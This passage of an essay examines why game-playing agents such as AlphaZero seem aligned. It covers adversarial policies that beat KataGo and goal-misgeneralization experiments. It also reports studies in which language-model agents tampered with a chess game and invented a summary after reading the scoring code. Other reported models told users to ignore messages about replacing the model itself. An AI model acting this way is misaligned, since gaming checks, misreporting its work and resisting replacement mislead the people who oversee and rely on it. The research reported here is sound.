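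MuZero also depends more than AlphaZero on the game staying the same. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains that training compares a few imagined steps with what happened next in a recorded episode. DeepMind used five steps. Nothing directly corrects the model on lines of play that never occurred in training, whereas AlphaZero uses the game's actual rules, which are correct in every position. In Atari video games, more search stopped helping MuZero at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its model was less accurate there than in Go.

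### Moves that change only the board

AlphaZero's network chooses among 4,672 possible moves in chess and 362 in Go, one for each point on the board plus a pass. The program sets the probability of any illegal move to zero. None of these moves can stop the clock, distract the opponent or alter the recorded result, so AlphaZero could not cheat even if it had learned a goal that cheating would help it achieve.

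This limit also keeps the reward exact. Suppose the program had one extra move, which overwrote the stored result with a win. Training includes some random exploration, so the program would sooner or later try this move, receive +1 and become more likely to choose it again. Its recorded wins would then no longer be wins at chess. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, considers this a general problem with real-world uses of reinforcement learning. The reward comes from the environment, so an agent can hijack the mechanism that produces it. Russell proposes that agents should treat the reward signal as information about what people want. An agent that hijacked the mechanism would then only lose information.

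In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues told language-model agents to beat a chess engine and gave them access to a computer, which let them do more than make chess moves. Some agents tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes this experiment and one on noughts and crosses as toy settings. The chess experiment does suggest that telling an agent to win doesn't rule out cheating when cheating is possible. But language models differ from AlphaZero in more than the actions available to them. For example, they have learned from human writing what files and chess engines are, so the tampering can't be attributed to the wider choice of actions alone.

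Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested language models for specification gaming, or reward hacking, in eight other settings. In the coding tasks, one test expects a wrong answer, so a model can pass every test only by writing code that returns that answer. In a sales task, a model can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models least often.

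In one of their experiments, the same models gamed the specification much less when they had the option of giving up on a task, though they didn't stop entirely. Adding an action can therefore improve behaviour if it gives the model an honest alternative to gaming the specification. AlphaZero is protected because none of its moves leads to anything its designers would object to, which matters more than how many moves it has.

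Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models in which the second was produced by giving the first more reinforcement learning. In every pair, the second model gamed its specification more, by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 43% in non-coding settings and 301% in coding settings. The extra training included maths and coding problems whose answers a program can check, so using verifiable rewards doesn't guarantee that a model won't learn to game its specification. Some of the increase may be due to greater skill, because the earlier models had trouble getting far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit anything.

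### No information about the world outside

In Go, AlphaZero's input is the last eight positions and the colour to move. Nothing in it distinguishes a training game from a match, except perhaps the opponent's moves. The program therefore cannot behave well only when someone is watching, or work out what a judge would like to see.

Language models do have information of this kind, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied it in a task where a model acts as an email assistant and decides which messages its user should read. In one version, a colleague suggests replacing the user's assistant for Slack, a workplace chat service, and in the other, the colleague suggests replacing the email assistant, which is the model itself. The gaming rate is the share of cases in which the model tells the user to ignore the message about replacing the email assistant, minus the share for the message about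 the Slack assistant. The model chooses between the same actions in both versions, so a difference must come from what the message means for the model.

In a multiple-choice task, the researchers told models that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer. This hint didn't change the available answers. The task had one of the highest average rates of gaming, although the figure may include models that didn't know the right answer or took the hint as an instruction.

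Misbehavior can also depend on both the information an agent has and the actions it can take. In a data-entry task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize several articles and found that one file was empty. It read the code that would score its work, saw that the code checked only the format, and invented a summary for the empty file. A model without access to the scoring code could still have invented a summary, but it would have had less reason to expect a high score.

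Game agents' ignorance of the outside world protects them from some failures, but other failures don't require knowledge of that world. The hide-and-seek agents received data only about themselves, the objects and other agents in their simulated space, and the time left to prepare. They found flaws in the simulation's physics without any information about their designers.

### Whether a Go move can be misaligned

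A more radical view is that playing Go well doesn't involve alignment at all. Go is a zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and a game between two programs affects nobody else. A good move is one that helps to win. On this view, calling AlphaZero aligned only means that it plays well, so its record provides no evidence about alignment.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky make a related point in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) about Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not choose a move for every position themselves, because then the program would have played no better than they did. They could not predict its individual moves, but they had good reason to expect that those moves would steer the game towards positions that the rules of chess define as wins.

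Bostrom and Yudkowsky think an agent that works across many domains presents a different kind of problem, because it will face situations that its designers never imagined and in which no rulebook defines a good outcome. Designers would have to specify good behaviour by its consequences, such as not harming people. They would also have to verify what the system is trying to do, because they can't check its behaviour in every context. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell likewise argues that the standard approach to AI will become less and less tenable in real-world uses, because people can't specify their objectives completely and correctly.

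An agent's goal can still make a difference in Go, even though the game offers very few ways to do harm. Winning and surrounding territory are different goals, even if they usually call for the same moves. The goal of winning also leaves many choices open. AlphaZero receives +1 whether it wins by half a point or by 50, so when several moves all lead to a certain win, the reward doesn't favour any of them. In a match between programs, the designers don't care which it chooses, but a teacher whose beginners practise against it may care a great deal.

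If Go agents look aligned only because Go leaves nothing to be misaligned about, then changing the board or a rule should at worst make them play badly. It should never produce a skilled agent pursuing the wrong goal, which would be possible under the sameness argument.

### Why no single factor gets the credit

The cases differ from AlphaZero in these respects:

| | AlphaZero | MuZero at board games | CoastRunners boat | Hide-and-seek agents | Language model at data entry |
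|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same game in training and use | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Score matches the intended result | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| True rules in the search | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Actions confined to the game | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| No information from outside | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Any means to the result is acceptable | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
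| Behaviour as intended | yes | yes | no | partly | not always |

AlphaZero and MuZero differ in only one of the possible causes, so comparing them is especially informative. MuZero and the boat also differ in only one row above the last, though they played different games and trained in different ways. The language model differs from AlphaZero in every row, so its failures are little evidence of which difference caused them.

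An agent that leaves a closed game usually faces the same conditions as a language model. Suppose a company moves from building a Go program to building a robot that delivers parcels in a city. The reward becomes a measurement, such as customer ratings. Nobody can give the robot's planner the true rules of a city. The robot's actions affect pedestrians and traffic, and it needs information about both to do its job. People care how a parcel arrives as well as whether it arrives. The robot also keeps meeting new situations, so it is no longer in the game it trained on. If it then misbehaves, any of these changes could be the cause, and if it behaves well, it isn't clear which of the protections it could do without.

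Some of these factors depend on each other, so researchers can't always remove them one at a time. Giving a chess agent access to the computer that runs the game widens its range of actions. It also makes the reward less exact, because the agent may now be able to change the score, and it puts everything else on the computer at risk. AlphaZero's exact reward and harmless moves are not fully separate explanations for its good record, since the reward is exact partly because the moves are harmless.

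A cleaner test would change only the positions the agent meets and keep the rules, the reward and the list of moves the same. In Go, a hostile opponent can change the positions in this way.

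## What the defeats of superhuman Go programs show

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned through self-play, much as AlphaZero did. With a modest amount of search, it is stronger than the best human players. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that beats KataGo almost every time, even though human beginners can beat that opponent. The board, rules and legal moves were the same as in KataGo's training, but the opponent and the positions it created were new.

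### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games it played. Their attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its only advantage was that it could run KataGo's network on any position, without access to the network's parameters.

The attacker learned in roughly the same way as AlphaZero, but by playing against KataGo instead of itself. It trained only on its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A network with random parameters almost always loses to a strong program, so Wang and colleagues first trained the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo. As the attacker's win rate rose, they moved on to stronger versions and then gave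 KataGo more search.

The first successful attack won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, and the rules KataGo trained with count every stone left on the board, including those that human players would agree to remove as dead. In 247 of 250 games, KataGo, playing without search, passed while the attacker's dead stones still kept its territory from counting. It lost all 247, although its network had put its chance of winning above 99.5% each time. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that people don't normally score games this way and that KataGo would win under a realistic judgement. The objection is fair as a point about Go, but KataGo had trained under exactly these rules and still misjudged them.

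Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change. This stopped the attack completely, so they trained a second attacker, which wins by capturing stones. Even without the ban on passing, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this attacker while running 4,096 simulations per move, about 30 times what Wang and colleagues estimate it needs to be superhuman. With ten million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the second attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and less than 2% as many games.

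The attacker is a weak Go player, ranked at about the level of a novice on a public Go server, so greater skill at Go doesn't explain its wins over KataGo. Human novices beat the attacker, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats every human who plays it normally.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the same trick against several leading programs. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate experiment in which a trained opponent won 65% of its games against a replica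 of AlphaZero running 800 simulations per move.

### What KataGo misjudged

In Go, a group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it has at least one liberty, an empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group inside KataGo's area and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, this took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. In such games, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

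David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. He explained the idea in a discussion of the online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. A simple way to count liberties is for each stone to add its own to the total from its eastern neighbour and pass the sum west, with similar counts running in the other directions. This can give the right answer on a chain of stones with two ends. On a ring, the count can pass its starting point and keep growing, so eight liberties might look like 16 or 24, and a group in danger might look safe.

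Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 1 in 1,000 games. The simple count is therefore almost always right, so training does little to replace it with a more complicated one.

The evidence that the ring matters is strong. Wang and colleagues broke the ring in some positions by changing the colour of one or two stones, which left the winner and the best move the same. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position very differently. The double-counting explanation is less certain, and Wu put the chance that it is broadly right at more than 70%.

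### Three attempts at a defence

Any amateur can learn to avoid this trap. To find out whether superhuman programs can too, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

Wu had already introduced the first in December 2022, when KataGo began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that contained rings, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but with more training it found slightly different rings that worked. Tseng and colleagues also discovered a "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones and needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a marker for each move that the rule forbids.

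For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat every attacker it had trained against, but it often lost to the ninth attacker and to another that the team trained separately.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single layer. This program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 simulations per move, but an attacker still beat it with rings. Convolution therefore can't fully explain the weakness, though this result doesn't contradict Wu's point about how rarely rings occur.

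These are some of the results that Tseng and colleagues report:

| Defence | Defender's simulations per move | Games won by attacker | Attacker's training compute as a share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Ring positions until May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Ring positions until December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions until December 2023 (gift attack) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
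| Ring positions until May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions until May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds (ninth attacker) | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds (separate attacker) | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The undefended program's share is 10% rather than 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The transformer's share is so high because that program trained only briefly, while its attacker's total includes all of the original attacker's training.

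The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which an agent fails and doesn't require training an attacker. If it works for Go, it might reduce the computing power needed. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still listed these attacks among the imperfections of programs like AlphaZero, but it relied on the earlier experiments and did not test a newer network.

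### Why self-play leaves gaps

Self-play reaches only a tiny fraction of the positions that the rules of Go allow. The attacker opens with moves that a copy of KataGo would hardly ever play. These moves are so poor that, in the game Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10.

Self-play can also preserve a mistake, because both players share it. Suppose that a vulnerable ring appears in a training game. Its owner doesn't defend it, because the network rates it as safe. The opponent uses the same network, so it is unlikely to attack. The ring survives, its owner may well win, and training then reinforces the wrong estimate. Tseng and colleagues suspect a problem of this kind, since a program that only plays an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may explore too little. In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge on a strategy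 that no opponent can exploit, but the defeats of KataGo show how far actual training can fall short.

An attacker makes the mistake matter more often. If vulnerable rings arise in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary games but in nearly every game against the attacker, the attacker has made them at least roughly 1,000 times as common. A program that loses whenever such a ring appears would still be quite likely to have a perfect record over several hundred ordinary games.

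In small games, researchers can measure the gaps directly. Grupen and colleagues made a trained AlphaZero play against itself but always choose the move its search ranked lowest. In 100,000 games of noughts and crosses on a 4×4 board, this uncovered more than 10,000 endgame positions where the network's evaluation was badly wrong. On the ordinary 3×3 board, the large errors disappeared when they trained a version that started its games from random legal positions. This supports the idea that missing experience causes the errors, but Go has far too many positions for the same remedy.

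Lan and colleagues looked for errors on a full-size Go board by adding one or two stones to positions from recorded games. They chose stones that should make almost no difference to either player's chances. When KataGo ran 50 simulations per move, they found positions in 13 of 19 games (68%) where it chose a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. In 11 of the games (58%), they found a position where its estimate of a player's chance of winning was wrong by at least that much. Wang and colleagues point out that an opponent couldn't normally create these positions, because one of the added stones may be a poor move by KataGo itself. The experiment therefore shows that KataGo makes large errors in some legal positions, but not that it would meet those positions in a match.

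Rarity is only part of the problem. The nine-round defender had played many games against ring attacks, yet it still lost to rings of a slightly different shape, which a human recognizes as the same trap. Whether a situation is familiar to the network therefore depends on how it generalizes as well as on the games it trained on, and extra examples help only with positions that it learns to treat alike.

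### A failure of skill or of goal

The obvious description of these defeats is that KataGo was trying to win and made a mistake. Its value function was wrong about who was winning, as a human player might be after a miscount.

Several observations support this reading. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning drops sharply when its search finally finds the capture. An expert on Wang's team selected ten positions from lost games, each the last in which KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 simulations, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten, but with 500,000 it chose a winning move in eight. If KataGo were pursuing some other goal, more search should have helped it achieve that goal, not win. The gift attack is also hard to explain as the pursuit of any goal, since giving away the two stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule against repetition. A commenter on *Beyond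 the Board*, a summary of the work on defences, thinks the later attacks work simply because the loss comes too many moves later for the network to detect it.

However, one can also describe the defeats as a failure of goal. KataGo mostly chooses moves that lead to positions its network rates highly, so if the network overrates rings, the program will play skilfully towards positions with doomed rings. On this reading, the value function is the program's real goal, much as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes places an agent's desires in its learned value function. The error, which Wu calls a misgeneralization, also arose in a similar way to a proxy goal. Two ways of counting liberties agreed in almost every training game, and the network apparently learned the simpler one, which gave the wrong count in an unusual situation.

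This description is too broad because it counts every misjudged position as a wrong goal. A chess player who overlooks a threat also steers towards a position that is worse than it looks, but that doesn't mean the player wanted to lose a queen. Once an agent learns what its move will lead to, it should stop choosing that move if it had only misjudged the position, but not if it has the wrong goal.

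KataGo's behaviour under more search looks like an error of judgement by this standard, but the test is not quite fair, because the search scores finished games by the true rules. With enough simulations, it would find winning moves whatever the network had learned to prefer. In practice, though, KataGo still chose a losing move in five other positions after a billion simulations.

A better test would use the network without search. Wang and colleagues found that a few channels in its 26th layer, each a grid of numbers covering the board, change sharply when a ring closes. They suggest intervening on these channels, which an experimenter could do by replacing the numbers with those from a nearly identical position in which the ring is broken. If the network then evaluated the danger correctly and chose moves that saved the game, the original fault was a miscount by a program that otherwise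 played to win. If its evaluation showed that the ring would lose the game and it still chose moves that kept the ring, that would be evidence of a different goal.

Until someone finds behaviour of the second kind, KataGo's defeats are better described as failures of skill. The case would be less clear for MuZero. Its search has no exact results to correct a value function that mistakes a loss for a win, so the mistaken result would in practice be its goal.

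### What the defeats mean for the good record

The defeats show that a program can face situations in deployment that its training didn't cover, even when the rules stay the same. This contradicts an assumption the sameness argument needs. Ordinary use may not reveal such a weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the one that defeated it.

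When KataGo failed, though, it lost games rather than skilfully pursuing a goal its designers never wanted. We would expect this if training on an exact reward produces the right goal but leaves gaps in skill, and also if Go gives an agent almost nothing to be misaligned about.

The defeats don't rule out a hidden proxy goal, because an opponent can change the positions but not what counts as a win. A program that aims to win and one that aims to finish with the higher score would both try to save the ring of stones, and only a change to the game itself could tell them apart.

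## Experiments that change the game after training

Researchers who build their own games can change features of the game as well as the positions an agent meets. They train an agent in levels where a proxy goal and the intended goal require the same behaviour, then change one feature so that the goals require different behaviour, and see which goal the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues reported the first experiments of this kind with deep reinforcement learning in 2021.

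### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points when it reaches a coin. Nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

They then placed the coin in random locations. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The agent had been trained with a correct reward and kept its skill, so this was goal misgeneralization.

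The success rate alone doesn't reveal this, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels, their agent got the moved coin 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a simple program that kept moving right with some random jumps. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it. Shah and colleagues also replicated the result and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed their agent's score.

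"Run to the end of the level" could still describe several goals. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was aiming for the end wall by letting it pass through. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going, so "move right" describes its policy better. Its value function, however, gave high values to scenes near the end of a level whether or not they contained a coin, and in a typical run its estimate peaked just before the wall. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

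### Mazes, keys and chests

In another game, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

Both of these proxies are places or directions, which may be easier to learn than objects. A second maze ruled out that explanation by putting the target, a yellow diagonal line, in a random place each time. For the test, Langosco and colleagues replaced the yellow line with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to get there. The agent had learned the wrong goal if the designers wanted lines but the right one if they wanted yellow things, and nothing in training distinguished the two.

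In the last game, each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

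Van Roy's agent that never leaves its stepping stone also treats a means as an end, but its designers rewarded it for staying there. This agent came to treat keys as valuable even though its designers specified the reward correctly and did not reward it for keys.

### Agents that could have done what was intended

An agent might score poorly after a change simply because the task has become too hard, so Shah and colleagues count only agents that could still achieve the intended goal. Their agent that kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters clearly meets this condition.

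In that game, an agent gains 1 point for each apple, loses 1 point each time it is attacked without a shield, and gets nothing for picking up shields. Shah and colleagues compared the shield-seeking agent, which had trained on 25-step episodes, with agents that had trained on 100- or 200-step episodes. Once the monsters had gone, the agents trained on longer episodes picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random. The shield-seeking agent could have collected apples instead, since it had done so in training.

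This agent's behaviour lay somewhere between the intended goal and a constant preference for shields, since it did not ignore apples altogether. Such a case makes it unclear how badly an agent must do before its goal counts as wrong. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define a low reward and that Shah and colleagues set no formal reference value. In the monster game, the agent trained on 200-step episodes is at least a sensible comparison.

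One of Shah and colleagues' examples comes from an agent that other researchers had built to learn by watching others, an ability they called cultural transmission. Unlike some of the other examples, it was not designed to fail. The agent moves through a 3D world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, though it could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

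Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it even though it could observe its own past rewards. It kept collecting penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, a capability failure that did less damage.

It is less certain that this agent meets their condition. They list crossing the terrain and imitating a partner among its capabilities, but not working out the order by itself. They say only that noticing the mistake would be straightforward in principle.

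A similar failure occurred in a language model without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model, ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknowns and then calculated an answer. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

### How much variety training needs

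The simplest remedy is to separate the goals during training. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that more randomness reduced it further. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, spreading the coin over the last 20% of each level was enough to make the agent seek it anywhere. The maze needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around the corner, the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

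Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how the failure depends on the share of levels that separate the goals, which they varied from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They used their own versions of the cheese maze and of keys and chests, along with a maze where the cheese usually lies on a dish. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents kept pursuing the proxy in the first two games until the share reached about 10%. In the dish maze, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

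They also tested a way of making rare levels count for more. A policy's regret on a level is the best possible score there minus the policy's own score:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the level, π is the policy, V is the average score, and the maximum is taken over all policies π′. Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training lets an adversary choose the mix that gives the current policy the most regret, then trains the policy to reduce that regret.

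The robot that delivers parcels to the blue tile could no longer pass with an average score of 0.999, because an adversary would choose only levels where the customer is somewhere else. The robot scores 0 on those levels and a better robot could score 1, so its regret is 1, which creates a strong training signal to change its behavior.

An adversary that looked only for low scores could waste effort on unsolvable levels, which have no regret because the best possible score on them is low too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent can see the whole level and its worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the minimum, its average score on any mix of the available levels is within 0.01 of the best possible.

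Real training only approximates this. One method stores the levels with the highest regret and trains on them repeatedly, and another also edits stored levels to produce similar ones. In the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods led the mouse to the cheese when 1% of levels separated the goals, while ordinary training failed at that share. The editing method succeeded in all three games at every share above zero, even 1 in 100,000, if it had the exact regret for each level.

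Calculating exact regret requires solving each level, which is possible for a small maze but not for most tasks. The practical alternative is to use the agent's best score so far on the level in place of the best possible score. In keys and chests, this made the editing method worse than ordinary training. The levels that distinguish the goals have few chests, so the agent rarely scores well on them by luck, and the estimated regret is too small.

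Designers can use these methods without knowing the proxy in advance, but they need to be able to generate levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal, with a correct reward in those levels. If none of the original levels separates the two, replaying them can't help, but editing them can if the edits can create a level that does.

Earlier remedies got the missing information from a human or a language model. Armstrong and colleagues had their program propose two possible rewards for CoinRun and asked a human which was right. This raised the program's success rate with the moved coin from 59.1% to 71.7%. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained the maze agent on GPT-4's preferences between routes. This helped in seven of ten settings, but not when the cheese had always been in the same square.

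### Predicting which goal an agent learns

If designers could predict an agent's goal from its training, they would know where to add variety. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects, such as a red cross, in mazes. Some learned a single target, and others learned two in sequence. Brown and Young then offered each agent pairs of objects, in 276 combinations, and recorded which object it reached first.

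The agents' preferences between these objects were mostly consistent, although nothing in training required them to be. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the agent's probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores. If A scores 2 higher than B, the agent should choose A about 88% of the time. In 89.7% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often.

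After the second stage of training, agents still valued features of the first target, even if the second target lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the second target's new features.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model, in which training raises the values of a target's features until they add up to a fixed total. Suppose that total is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next target is a red plus sign, red already provides 2, so training adds only 1 to red and 1 to plus. The agent ends up valuing red at 3, cross at 2 and plus at 1. If it had trained only on the red plus, it would have valued red and plus at 2 each. In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others. The model successfully predicted the preferences of agents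 with two training stages after being fitted only to agents with one.

These agents generally preferred shape to colour, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines apparently preferred colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated that preference with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. A computer image stores amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by its green values alone. When such an agent must choose between a red line and a yellow gem on a black background, it goes to the gem because the red line has no green, and it therefore appears to prefer yellow.

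When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line, but others still chose the gem. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and which training levels are selected. Reliance on one colour channel explained much, but not all, of the variation. Brown and Young trained each agent with one seed, one type of network and one algorithm, so their predictions may not hold for other set-ups.

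A single agent may have more than one goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a version of the mouse that had trained with cheese anywhere in a 5×5 region at the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three measures of distance, such as how far away the cheese was, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. In one layer of the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese. By changing one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer, the researchers could often send the mouse to a different part of the maze. The agent had learned something about both the cheese and the corner, and its choice between them depended on the situation.

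Such problems would be easier to detect if people could read the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains decision trees as policies, which choose an action through a series of simple tests. In a small grid where the target was always in the top right corner, people could see from the tree that the agent had not learned to look for the target elsewhere. The method is promising for small problems, but a tree that could play Go would probably be too large to read.

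### Planned and unplanned correlations

Langosco and colleagues deliberately put the coin at the end of every level. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce failures, including one in which an agent harvests trees too fast, and that these examples are weak evidence of how likely such failures are in practice. The networks were also small, and the one controlling the mouse had 3.5 million parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralization, which suggests that equally clear examples from large systems are scarce.

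*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that, under two assumptions, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in other situations. The assumptions are that two goals have the same best policies throughout training, and that training may produce any capable agent that does well during training. Like the experiments, the proof does not show how often this will happen.

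The experiments rule out two simple explanations of why game agents look aligned. One is that a correct reward is enough to give an agent the intended goal, and the other is that a closed game is too harmless to contain a wrong goal. The CoinRun agent had a correct reward, and its game has fixed rules and affects nothing outside itself. Yet when researchers changed the game, the agent skilfully pursued the wrong goal.

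People who worry about the failure can also reply that unplanned correlations are harder to notice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) looked for them in standard Atari games. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's, and agents learned to rely on it. The agents play worse when the opponent stands still after hitting the ball, even though this should make the game no harder. Researchers who only checked which parts of the screen affected the agent's choices might have missed this, because those parts included the ball as well as both paddles.

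Blüml and colleagues altered other games too, mostly to make them easier, such as by stopping all the cars in a road-crossing game. They chose 15 alterations and tested them on people as well as agents. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the deep learning agent that coped best overall, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, since people could adapt during their 15 minutes with the altered game while the agents had finished learning. Blüml and colleagues also picked alterations they already knew caused trouble for most agents. The result is good evidence that unplanned correlations affect ordinary, widely studied games, but it doesn't show what share of them cause failures.

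### A wrong goal or a misleading feature

I think Blüml and colleagues go too far in calling the Pong agents misaligned. An agent that loses track of the ball when the opponent stops moving has relied on a misleading feature, but it isn't skilfully pursuing another goal. To count as having a wrong goal, it would have to do something like follow the opponent's paddle for its own sake, even when that loses points.

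Image classifiers have the same weakness. Shah and colleagues describe one that was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. They suggest one can interpret this as a goal of detecting rulers. But a classifier only produces a label, so it is hard to tell a wrong goal from a mistake about what the picture shows. An agent acts over many steps, and each step gives some evidence of what it is trying to reach. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this as the difference between learning a shortcut reward and learning a shortcut policy.

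Langosco and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They compare how probable an agent's path τ is under two descriptions:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first is the probability of the agent's behavior if it pursues some reward R, averaged over the possible rewards with weights η(R). The second is the probability of the same behavior if the agent follows some fixed rule d, such as "turn left at a wall", averaged over the possible rules. If the agent earns little reward and the first probability is higher than the second, it counts as pursuing a wrong goal.

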